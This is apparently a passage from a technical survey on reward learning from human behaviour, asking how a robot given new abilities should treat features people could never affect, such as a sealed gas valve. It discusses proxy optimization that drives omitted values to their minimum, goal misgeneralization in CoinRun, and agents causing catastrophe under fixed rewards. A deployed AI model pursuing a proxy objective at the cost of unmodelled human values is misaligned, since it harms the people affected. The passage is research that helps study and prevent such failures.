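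The experiment measured the effect of each type of error in four simulated grids, each with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best path in its choice set, the paths it could choose from. The robot then inferred the reward weights twice, once assuming the correct choice set and once assuming the wrong one, and planned a path from each estimate. Regret is the true reward lost by assuming the wrong set, so it is negative where the mistake helped. Each type of error was tested in 24 runs.

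| Class | Options the robot assumes | Best option open to the human? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | only some of the human's | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | all of the human's, and others | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | some of the human's, and others | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | all of the human's, and others | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | some of the human's, and others | no | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the typical mistake did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which alone would account for half of the average. In such runs, the human's path can be the worst one in the set the robot assumes. The human takes a long path through lava because the only alternative was slightly worse. The robot assumes that shorter paths with less lava were available, so it infers that the human likes both lava and long paths.

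Swapping the two choice sets turns a case of A1 into a case of A2, or vice versa, and flips the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret over such swaps is zero if the human would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

A robot that thinks Alice can open the panel assumes she has all her real options plus some extra ones. The error belongs to A2 if she likes the valve where it is, and to B2 if she would have turned it. Freedman and colleagues explain that B2 is milder than B3 because the robot's set also contains the options the human rejected. As long as the human had more than one option, at least one of those rejected must be worse than the one chosen.

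That protection fails for a single feature out of reach, even if Alice had thousands of other choices, because all of them leave the valve where it is. Suppose the robot's set pairs every option she really had with "valve turned" and "valve not turned", and the values simply add. Let $v$ be how much she would like the valve turned. The probability of what she did is then

$$\frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C_H}e^{r(c')}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{v}},$$

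where $r(c)$ is the value of everything else about her choice. The second factor is the probability for someone who had a free choice about the valve and left it alone. If she would in fact like it turned, with $v=3$, each observation favours the opposite value, $v=-3$, by about 20 to 1. An error in B2 can therefore contain the sort of reversal that makes B3 so bad, confined to one feature.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to assume a choice set that is too large, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is reasonable advice for paths across a grid, although their choice sets were mostly random and the difference between A2 and B2 is small enough to be due to chance. But for features that people could never affect, assuming too large a set makes the agent confident that people like things as they are, when it has no evidence that they do. This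 assumption is cautious where the existing state is good, but mistaken where people are putting up with something they couldn't fix.

Another test used a more realistic restriction. The simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the human had considered and rejected that path, and this one error resulted in a regret of 0.666, almost three times the average for B2.

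### Robustness at human strength

A robot can misread evidence about an object's strength as well as evidence about Alice's wishes. Suppose people have bumped into a shelf of glasses 300 times and broken nothing. If every bump has the same independent probability $p$ of breaking a glass, the probability of this record is $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p=1\%$ it is about 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the breakage rate is below about 1%. (Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure.)

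Even for bumps of the same kind, this bound offers limited reassurance. If the true rate were at the bound, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the next 300 bumps would break something. A robot that cleans all day might reach 300 bumps in a month, while a family might take ten years.

For harder bumps, the record gives no bound at all without a model of how damage grows with force. Let $F$ be the force of a bump, with the usual human bump as 1, and suppose

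$$p(F)=1-e^{-aF^{k}},$$

where $a$ and $k$ depend on the glasses. The 300 bumps limit $a$ to about 0.01. If $k=1$, a bump ten times as hard breaks a glass with a probability of at most 9.5%. If $k=2$, the bound is 63%, and if $k=3$ it is practically 100%. Bumps at human strength can't tell us which value of $k$ is right, because with a small enough $a$ any value fits a record without breakages. To get the bound at ten times the force back down to 1% with $k=3$, we would need 300,000 bumps without a breakage, and we would also have to know that $k$ was 3.

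The formula assumes that damage grows smoothly, but it may instead happen suddenly. If the shelf stays on its brackets until the force slightly exceeds what a person can exert, and then comes off the wall, the human record may show no damage at all.

The times people bump into things are also a biased sample, because people move more carefully near things that break. So the glasses might be intact because they are tough or because people took care around them. RLSP treats an intact vase as a sign of care because the robot already knows that vases break when someone walks into them. A robot that had to learn how glass behaves from the same house could conclude instead that the glasses are tough, and stop being careful around them.

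Similar reasoning applies to things that aren't physical objects, such as political beliefs. People seem to hold on to many of these despite a great deal of argument, but most of that argument has come from other people, who have limited time and know little about each listener. This gives us some evidence about how one more human canvasser would affect those beliefs, but much less about the effect of a system that could hold a separate, well-informed conversation with every voter. To extrapolate from one to the other, we would again need a model of how the effect grows with the effort, and the record of human persuasion might not vary enough for us to build one.

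A label that a feature is robust should include the range of forces, frequencies and methods that people have tried on it. "Robust to anything a person has done by hand" may be a good enough label for a household robot with weak motors, but it stops being good enough when someone fits stronger motors, even if the robot's list of possible actions stays the same.

### New actions and relevant features

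More often, though, an upgrade adds new actions, and these can change which features the agent has any reason to touch. Zhang and colleagues provide a way to work this out. They call a policy dominating if it would be the best safe policy under some possible set of permissions. If $\Phi^A_?$ is the set of unknown features, and $\Pi_\Phi$ is the set of policies that leave the locked features and the unknown features in $\Phi$ unchanged, the dominating policies are

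$$\Gamma=\Big\{\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\Phi}V^{\pi}:\Phi\subseteq\Phi^A_?\Big\},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$. A relevant feature is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy would change. The agent has no reason to ask about the others, because whatever it was allowed to do, its best plan would leave them alone.

In their gridworld, the best alternative to crossing the carpet is to move box $b_1$ and open door $d_2$. The next best is to move box $b_2$ instead of $b_1$, and the slowest is to walk around the boxes and only open $d_2$. Suppose the carpet route takes 8 steps and the others take 10, 12 and 14.

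Zhang and colleagues find the relevant features by planning repeatedly. With every unknown feature free to change, the robot crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. They then lock the carpet and plan again. The new route adds $b_1$ and $d_2$ to the list of relevant features. Locking the carpet and $b_1$ adds $b_2$, and locking the carpet and both boxes produces the slowest route, which adds nothing. Box $b_3$ and door $d_3$ never appear, so they are irrelevant. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the algorithm skips 11 of them because they would only lead to routes it has already found.

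Now give the robot a new ability and repeat the calculation. The results depend on what the new routes cost and what they change:

| New ability | New routes | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | carpet, $b_1$, $b_2$, $d_2$ |
| outdoor wheels | 6 steps, opening $d_3$ | $d_3$, carpet, $b_1$, $b_2$, $d_2$ |
| slow climbing | 11 steps, no side effects | carpet, $b_1$, $d_2$ |
| jumping over the carpet | 7 steps, no side effects | none |
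| a long arm | 6 steps, turning the gas valve; 9 steps, no side effects | valve, carpet |

The climbing robot no longer needs the route that moves $b_2$, because climbing is quicker. The jumping robot always has a better route than any that causes a side effect, so it needn't ask about anything. But outdoor wheels give the robot a reason to open $d_3$, which it could already open, because its quickest route now goes through it. Since $d_3$ is an exterior door, it may be the one that lets out the cat.

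The set of relevant features can therefore grow or shrink when the robot gets new actions. Its reach cannot shrink. If $\Pi\subseteq\Pi'$, any two policies that made a difference to a feature before the upgrade are still available after it, so

$$R(\Pi)\subseteq R(\Pi').$$

This assumes that the upgrade only adds actions. A robot that gets an arm but becomes too heavy for the stairs can no longer carry out some of its old policies, and its reach may have grown in some ways and shrunk in others.

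The long arm is the most troublesome case in the table. The upgrade makes the average question harder, although it seems to make the robot easier to supervise by cutting the relevant features from four to two. The three features that dropped out were two boxes and a door, which Alice has handled for years. The one that came in is the valve, which she has never been able to touch.

Zhang and colleagues' robot would do no damage in any of these cases, because it treats unknown features as locked. The danger comes from using the list of relevant features for something it was not designed to do. "Irrelevant" means the present robot has no reason to change a feature, but a designer in a hurry could easily read it as "robust". If the designer marks $d_3$ as free because it never mattered, the robot will open it as soon as it has its new wheels. The valve may not be on the list if the designer left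 it out of the model because the old robot could not reach it.

### Attributes left out of the objective

None of this shows how bad the damage could get. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about objectives that leave out some of what people care about. A reward inferred from human behaviour is such an objective if it gives zero weight to something people value.

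In their model, a state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, defined so that people always prefer more of each. Human utility $U$ depends on all $L$ attributes. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only $J<L$ of them and increases with each of those $J$. Because the attributes draw on limited resources, a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

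Their first result is that if the robot's optimization settles on a state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimizing.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a small example in which people value two goods, $x$ and $y$, at $x+y$, but a robot optimizes a proxy that counts only $x$. The possible states satisfy $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and neither good can fall below zero. The robot starts at $x=y=3$, where utility is 6. It can raise $x$ to about 3.58 without changing $y$, which also raises utility. Beyond that, it can raise $x$ only by lowering $y$. Utility is back to 6 at $x=4$ and $y=2$, and it falls to about 4.25 when $x$ reaches its maximum of about 4.25 and $y$ is zero.

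If we lower the floor of $y$ to −5, the robot gains less than a tenth of a unit of $x$ and utility falls to about −0.7; at a floor of −10, utility falls to about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes this example. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below $u$. Then for any such proxy and any $u$, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below.

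Because the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact, the proxy reaches a highest value somewhere in it. From there the robot can still give up a little of the omitted attribute to gain a little of one in the proxy, provided the floor allows it. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than $u$. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum will also end up with utility below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, some proxy and some path of optimization keep bringing utility back to an acceptable level.

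Compactness follows, for example, if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, the cost of another unit never becomes negligible, and the returns each attribute gives for the resources it uses diminish towards zero. These assumptions are fairly ordinary in economics.

The proof requires that the robot can trade away the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that holds all omitted attributes at their starting levels. If its proxy values the other attributes correctly given those levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They present this as a way to make a powerful robot safe, though they expect it to be hard to implement. A weak robot also meets the condition if the omitted attributes are out of its reach, so its objective can be badly incomplete for years and still work well. If an upgrade then brings one of those attributes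 within reach, the robot can trade it away with the same objective as before, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem has several limitations, most of which Neth points out. It predicts a loss only if the floor is low enough. In the example with floors of zero, a robot that starts at $x=y=2$, where utility is 4, ends at 4.25, leaving people slightly better off. The theorem also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, because every possible state is then worth at least that limit, and the set of possible states is not compact. This restriction is serious because things may well have a limit to how bad they can get, and an agent could still do a great deal of harm before reaching it. And the theorem describes only where optimization ends up, not how long that takes.

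Some of the earlier examples also fit poorly with the requirement that people always want more of each attribute. A gas valve's position, for example, isn't something people want more of. We could use "safety of the gas supply" as the attribute instead, but then the robot would have to know how the valve affects safety. The attributes must also compete. If turning the valve gained the robot nothing, not even a saved step, the robot would have no reason to turn it, even with a weight of zero on the valve.

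Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. Some omitted feature must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the current one. Combined with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, this implies that if the robot's optimization settles, it leaves people worse off than when it started. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not an assumption that losses can be unlimited. It holds for oxygen, since no amount of anything else would compensate people for having none. It probably fails for Alice's vase, which she might give up for a large enough benefit.

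Adding the missing attributes to the objective would not be enough, because the objective could still trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that have this flaw even though they increase with every attribute people care about. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing agent values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, yet its best plan may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that a proxy of this kind can bring utility down to a given level $\eta$ or below, however the agent optimizes, exactly when some state on the frontier is worth no more than $\eta$. This shows that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. It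 still matters for the valve, because the robot could learn that Alice cares about the valve without learning how much.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the true goal plus random error. Optimizing the measure does little harm when the error follows a normal distribution, but the harm can be severe when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Omitting an attribute from the objective is worse than ordinary random error in one respect, because an agent can keep pushing that attribute in the same direction for as long as doing so increases its measured score.

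In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that in complex environments, a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe with almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would probably never get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

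Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Where the likelihood is flat, Alice's behaviour provides none of the information about the valve. They conclude that avoiding catastrophe with a fixed reward of this kind requires limiting what the agent can do, and that the right limit can even make the agent useful. In Neth's example, a robot that started at $x=y=3$ and had to stop before $x=4$ would leave people better off. But to find that stopping point, its designers would have to know what $y$ is worth.

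## Whether labels from familiar features carry over to new ones

A plumber who has never been to Alice's house would still leave her sealed gas valve alone, because he has learned elsewhere that gas can kill people and that people care very much about staying alive. If a robot could reason in the same way, it might use what it learned from features people can affect to decide how to treat features they can't.

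### Shared attributes

RLSP gives every feature its own weight, so nothing the robot learns about the stove changes its estimate for the valve. Suppose instead that a feature's weight depends on a list of attributes $x_i$, such as how much a change would cost to put right and how much danger it would pose to living things:

$$\theta_i=w^{\top}x_i.$$

Suppose a broken vase scores 2 for cost and 0 for danger, and the robot infers a weight of −2 from Alice's behaviour. A stove left on scores 1 for cost and 4 for danger, and her behaviour implies a weight of −9. The robot can then work out that each unit of cost adds −1 to the weight and each unit of danger adds −2. If turning the valve scores 1 for cost and 5 for danger, its weight is −11, which is worse than anything Alice has had to avoid.

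This is the best case for labels carrying over, because the robot can learn the two things it needs separately. It can learn what the valve does from a manual, and how much Alice minds danger from the way she treats her stove.

The calculation works only for attributes that vary among the things Alice can affect. If turning the valve would cut off the whole street, and nothing she handles affects anyone else's house, then the weight on trouble for the neighbours stays at its prior. The equation may also need a term for whatever the attributes miss, giving $\theta_i=w^{\top}x_i+\varepsilon_i$. Her behaviour can then reveal $\varepsilon_i$ for the stove but never for the valve.

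Some systems already use human labels to predict labels for states where nobody gave feedback. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), people mark a robot's actions as having no, mild or severe negative side effects, and a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) predicts the severity in the remaining states. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured how well such predictions carry over. A classifier learned from a simulated overseer's feedback to recognise an agent's blind spots in Catcher, a simple game. With strict feedback on randomly chosen states, its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.996 on states the feedback had covered and 0.994 on new ones. With lenient feedback, which marked fewer blind spots, the scores were 0.825 and 0.700.

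Those are good results, but the new states came from the same game. Observations from demonstrations and corrections are correlated, so the classifiers also did worse with that feedback than with feedback on random states. Human evidence about a house is much more like the demonstrations than the random sample.

### Nine out of ten

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the sample. Suppose the robot has labels for ten features of some class, say fittings that carry gas or water, and nine of them are fragile. It starts with a uniform prior over $q$, the proportion of the class that is fragile. The probability that an eleventh is fragile is then

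$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^{10}(1-q)\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{9}(1-q)\,dq}=\frac{1/132}{1/110}=\frac{10}{12}\approx 0.83.$$

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary fragile feature and one imaginary robust one to the count. It assumes that the features are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels among them would not change the probability of any pattern of labels. If we have labelled ten features and want to apply the rule to an eleventh, we must be able to treat the eleventh as a random draw from the same pool.

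The ten features have labels because people could reach them, so the valve, which people couldn't reach, isn't a random draw from the same group. This could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, people mostly label what worries them. Suppose a house has 100 features, 30 of them fragile, and its owners have labelled nine of the fragile ones and one of the others. Then 90% of the labelled features are fragile, but only 23% of the remaining 90 are.

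On the other hand, fitters tend to put panels over dangerous things. If they cover half of all fragile fittings but only a tenth of the robust ones, a panel multiplies the odds of fragility by five. Odds of 5 to 1 become 25 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. The robot can use this evidence because somebody chose to install the panel, just as somebody chose to build the house of cards. It has no such evidence for the atmosphere, since nobody put a panel around it.

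If the robot doesn't know which way the bias runs, it can allow for the possibility that features out of reach have a different rate. Suppose it gives a probability of one half to the valve sharing the rate of the ten, and otherwise knows nothing about it. The probability that the valve is fragile is

$$0.5\times 0.83+0.5\times 0.5\approx 0.67.$$

Labelling more familiar features hardly helps. If 900 of 1,000 turned out to be fragile, the figure would rise only to 0.70, and it would stay there if Alice labelled more and found the same proportion fragile. The link between familiar and new features limits the figure, and only features that were once out of reach and have since come within it can test that link.

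### Rewards that agree until the dynamics change

A learned reward might seem to travel better than a list of labels, since it is supposed to capture what someone wants and not merely what they did. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly how much of it behaviour reveals. They assume a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann model, with a discount factor $\gamma$ for future rewards and a parameter $\lambda$ for how randomly she chooses. If we know her policy $\pi$ perfectly, then for any function $v$ of the state, the reward

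$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces that policy, and no other rewards do. The function $v$ turns out to be the value she places on each state, counting everything that follows, and her behaviour doesn't determine it at all. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one.

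Two states are enough to show the trouble this can cause. Alice has a water pump that is either on or off. Pressing a button switches it from one to the other, and leaving the button alone keeps the pump as it is. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and compare two rewards:

| State and action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| off, leave alone | 0 | 1 |
| off, press | 0 | 10 |
| on, leave alone | 1 | 1 |
| on, press | 1 | −8 |

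Reward 1, which is what Alice wants, gives one point for every step that starts with the pump running. Reward 2 adds $v(s)-0.9\,v(s')$ to Reward 1, where $v$ is 10 when the pump is off and 0 when it is on. With Alice's pump, pressing is better than waiting by 0.9 under both rewards when the pump is off, and waiting is better than pressing by 0.9 when it is on, so she would behave identically under either reward.

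The robot might later get a newer pump that starts by itself if left alone. Pressing the button while this pump is off resets its timer and keeps it off. Under reward 1, the robot waits and the pump starts. Reward 2 gives 10 for each press because pressing used to start the pump, so under reward 2 the robot presses the button forever, for a total of 100. It would even switch off a running pump to begin pressing, since the loss of 8 is small by comparison.

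RLSP couldn't have learned reward 2, because its rewards depend only on the state, not the action. Under that restriction, adding $v$ is allowed only if $\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$ is the same for every action. Alice's behaviour then leaves undetermined exactly those rewards whose expected total she couldn't influence. The valve is the obvious example. A proof by Cao and colleagues also implies that, in a house that alternates between day and night whatever she does, a bonus of $c$ for each day and a penalty of $c/\gamma$ for each night would leave her behaviour unchanged. The restriction is an assumption about Alice, though, and it would be wrong if she hated the click of the button.

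#### A second environment

Cao and colleagues also prove that watching the same person in two environments can settle her reward up to a constant. The environments must be "value-distinguishing", which means that the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde{\mathcal T}(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more intuitive version, in which identification fails if one can shape the reward in each environment so that the two results coincide.

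The two pumps pass this test. The equations for a running pump force $w=\tilde w$, and those for a stopped pump then force $w$ to be constant. Someone who watched Alice use both pumps could rule out reward 2.

The valve fails it, as we would expect from Rolland and colleagues' result about exogenous variables. Let $w$ be 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut. If nothing she does in either environment moves the valve, each side of the equation is $w$ times a constant, so we can choose $\tilde w$ to make the two sides equal, even if her patience differs between the environments.

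Even where identification works in principle, two similar environments may be of little use, because small errors in estimating the person's policy become large errors in the reward. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of rewards that each leaves undetermined. The larger the second of these angles, the better the learned reward transfers to a new environment. They also guarantee transfer, up to a small error, to dynamics close enough to the original. This guarantee helps with modest upgrades, but not with a robot that can open a panel nobody else can open, because that ability is a large change to the dynamics of the valve.

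Whether a reward transfers can also depend on the direction. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a reward taught in one gridworld works in a second with a different layout, but a reward taught in the second can fail in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that first cycles through the available dynamics, then requests demonstrations where they would be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Its error shrinks towards zero for the available dynamics, but for any others the guarantee holds only up to an irreducible bias, which comes from parts of the reward that demonstrations under the available dynamics can't reveal.

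#### Outcomes that never happened

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. This makes transfer much harder. When Alice turns her stove's knob, the pipe never cracks, so her behaviour fits any reward for "turned the knob and the pipe cracked". A robot with a stronger grip might crack the pipe once in a hundred turns. Cracks would then add an average of 10,000 to the reward for turning the knob if the learned reward for a crack happened to be a million, or subtract 10,000 if it happened to be minus a million.

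Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between training and use, then for any expected value, some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly gives the action that value. They note that the theorem requires rewards that depend on outcomes, so it doesn't apply to RLSP. But people do care about outcomes, and a model that can't express this avoids the ambiguity by assuming they don't.

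They add that if an agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others. The tendency to generalise from the stove to the valve is one such bias.

### Constraints learned from safe behaviour

A robot could try to infer only what Alice never does, rather than what she wants. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, CoCoRL, that does this. CoCoRL takes safe demonstrations of various tasks, all assumed to obey the same constraints. Each constraint sets a limit $\xi_j$ on a cost, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\phi_j$.

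Write $F(\pi)$ for the discounted feature totals that policy $\pi$ produces on average. CoCoRL allows a new policy only if its totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones, that is, if they are a weighted average $\sum_i\lambda_iF(\pi_i)$ with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Every such policy is safe, because

$$\phi_j^{\top}F(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j^{\top}F(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

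Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set would be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraints fit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy.

Alice never turns the valve, so "valve turned" has a total of zero in every demonstration and in every average of them. Any plan that turns the valve falls outside the hull, and CoCoRL forbids it. RLSP gives the valve a weight of zero based on the same behaviour, and so permits the robot to turn it. The results differ only because the two methods treat missing evidence differently. CoCoRL would forbid turning the valve even if Alice wanted someone to turn it, and it would give no protection if the designers had left the valve off the list of features.

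The guarantee still holds when the dynamics change, provided the features and constraints stay the same, because the inequality depends only on the feature totals, not on how the robot produces them. In one test, CoCoRL learned constraints in 10 × 10 gridworlds where the agent sometimes moved at random, then used them where its moves always worked. In another, it learned constraints at a road junction among defensive drivers, then used them to cross among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both tests. Reusing the best demonstrated policy became unsafe when the environment changed, and inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies even without a change.

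These tests changed how reliably moves worked or how other drivers behaved, but they did not give the agent power over something the demonstrators couldn't affect. The inequality suggests that CoCoRL would still be safe in that case, but it might be much less useful. At the junction, the car stood still when its optimizer found no policy inside the hull. For a robot with many new abilities, most of the useful plans might lie outside the hull.

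#### A constraint fitted to one driver

Other methods infer a constraint from the rewarding behaviour that a demonstrator avoids, as in the experiment where volunteers walked around an obstacle. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that the inferred constraint covers more than the demonstrator wanted to avoid. For example, someone who drives through a forest without hitting a tree also stays out of every position from which her car could no longer avoid the tree. Her driving would look the same whether the rule was "don't hit the tree" or "don't get into those positions". The method learns the larger set, known as the backward reachable tube, and its size depends on her car.

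The test used simulated vehicles steering around a circular obstacle. One vehicle could change its speed and turn about twice as sharply as the other, and the constraint inferred from the less agile one ruled out a larger area. A more agile robot that inherits this constraint will therefore be too cautious. A constraint learned from a very agile vehicle closely matches the obstacle itself, and a less agile robot can plan safely around it if its planner accounts for its own limits.

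So in this case more ability leads to unnecessary caution rather than damage. That is reassuring, but the demonstrator could have hit the tree, and it was her decision not to. In the idealized version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, the inferred constraint is

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where each $\rho$ is how often someone visits state $s$. The learner in the numerator pursues the reward without any constraint. Where it goes and the expert never does, $\hat c$ is infinite and the state is forbidden. But if both of them are in Alice's position, neither ever reaches "valve turned", and the formula divides zero by zero. A neural network trained on these visits will still output some number for that state, and the number will reflect how the network interpolates.

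If the learner has the robot's arm but the expert has only Alice's hands, the numerator is positive and the state is forbidden. The robot would then make the same cautious mistake as a robot that wrongly believes Alice could open the panel.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only what all of them forbid. This should remove the parts that depend on a particular car and leave the tree. It could be risky for the valve, because a single network that happened to mark "valve turned" as safe would remove the ban.

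They also suggest building constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics. *ILCL* (2025) gives this some support. Its method learns constraints about the order and timing of events, and a robot that learned in simulation to keep stable contact applied the rule to real pegs and shallow holes in new set-ups. Contact means the same thing in the simulator and on the bench, and both the demonstrator and the robot can make or break it.

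*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fits a model of the dynamics to safe demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as probably forbidden. The robot can therefore learn a rule without anyone breaking it. But the model is fitted to the expert's own movements, and the generated behaviour stays close to them. Thirty years of Alice cooking include no examples of the valve turning, so a model fitted to those years gives no sound basis for simulating it.

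### When a concept divides

All these methods assume that the features keep their meaning in the new setting. Suppose Alice wants the gas off at night. For her, "the gas is off" means both that the stove's knob is at zero and that no gas is flowing, and she has never had to choose between the two. A robot that can reach the valve could stop the flow while leaving the knob open. The kitchen would be safe only until somebody reopened the valve.

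In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses model splintering, which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down as an agent moves to a new or more detailed picture of the world. His slides, *“Generalised” models*, give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Someone could hold all those loyalties without conflict then, but the break-up of Yugoslavia forced people to choose between them, and their earlier behaviour might not have shown which they would choose.

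The proposed solution is concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues define in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. Armstrong argues in *concept extrapolation key posts* that training data are always insufficient, so an aligned AI would have to do this better than people do. The agent has to notice that a concept has divided, work out the possible ways to extend it, and then choose between them or act in a way that respects several.

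The main test uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents trained this way tend to run to the end of the level even when the coin is somewhere else.

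In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong and his co-authors describe an agent they built called ACE. It trained on the usual levels, where the coin is at the end, and then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, which gave it no reward information. By comparing the new levels with the old, it formed two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. One extra bit of information determined which it pursued. ACE then went back for coins where a standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level.

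This is an impressive result from one bit, and shows that an agent can discover an ambiguity from unlabelled experience. But the test was small, because ACE had only two candidates to choose from and could already reach both the coin and the end of the level during training. Ordinary variety in training can also solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Alice's kitchen lacks even that much variety, because the knob's position has always matched the flow of gas.

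A "prudent" version of ACE did without the extra bit and maximized the average of the two rewards. That is sensible in CoinRun, where an agent can often collect the coin and then run to the end. It offers less protection when the two rewards conflict. A plan worth 3 if Alice cares about the flow and −2 if she cares about the knob averages 0.5, so the robot would carry it out. To do better, the robot would have to get the extra bit from Alice, who has never seen what is behind the panel.

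## Asking people about things they could never affect

Alice can't open the panel, but she can say how she would feel if someone else opened it and turned the valve. We can ask her to compare two evenings that differ only in the valve, even though she could never have produced one of them herself. Her answer may therefore contain information that her behaviour does not.

To see how, we can apply the Boltzmann model to answers instead of actions. If $F(A)$ and $F(B)$ hold the feature totals of two outcomes, the probability that she says she prefers $A$ is

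$$P(A\succ B\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\theta^{\top}(F(A)-F(B))\big)},$$

and the evidence about the weight of feature $i$ depends on the slope

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\ln P(A\succ B\mid\theta)=\big(F_i(A)-F_i(B)\big)\big(1-P(A\succ B\mid\theta)\big).$$

Alice can't change the valve's total, so the slope is zero for any two outcomes she could bring about. But someone can ask her about outcomes in which the totals differ.

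Suppose that having the valve turned would make her worse off by $v$. If we ask whether she would rather the robot left it alone, she says yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$, which is 0.5 if she doesn't care and 0.993 if $v=5$. A yes is therefore about twice as likely if $v=5$ as if she doesn't care. This is weak evidence, but thirty years of watching her cook gave none, because what she did was exactly as likely in either case.

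Asking her questions can also reveal how much she cares, which is hard to infer from an intact vase. Suppose the robot knows that a broken vase would be a loss of 5 to her and asks whether she would rather put up with that or the turned valve. If she chooses the broken vase, her answer favours $v=5$ over $v=1$ by about 28 to 1.

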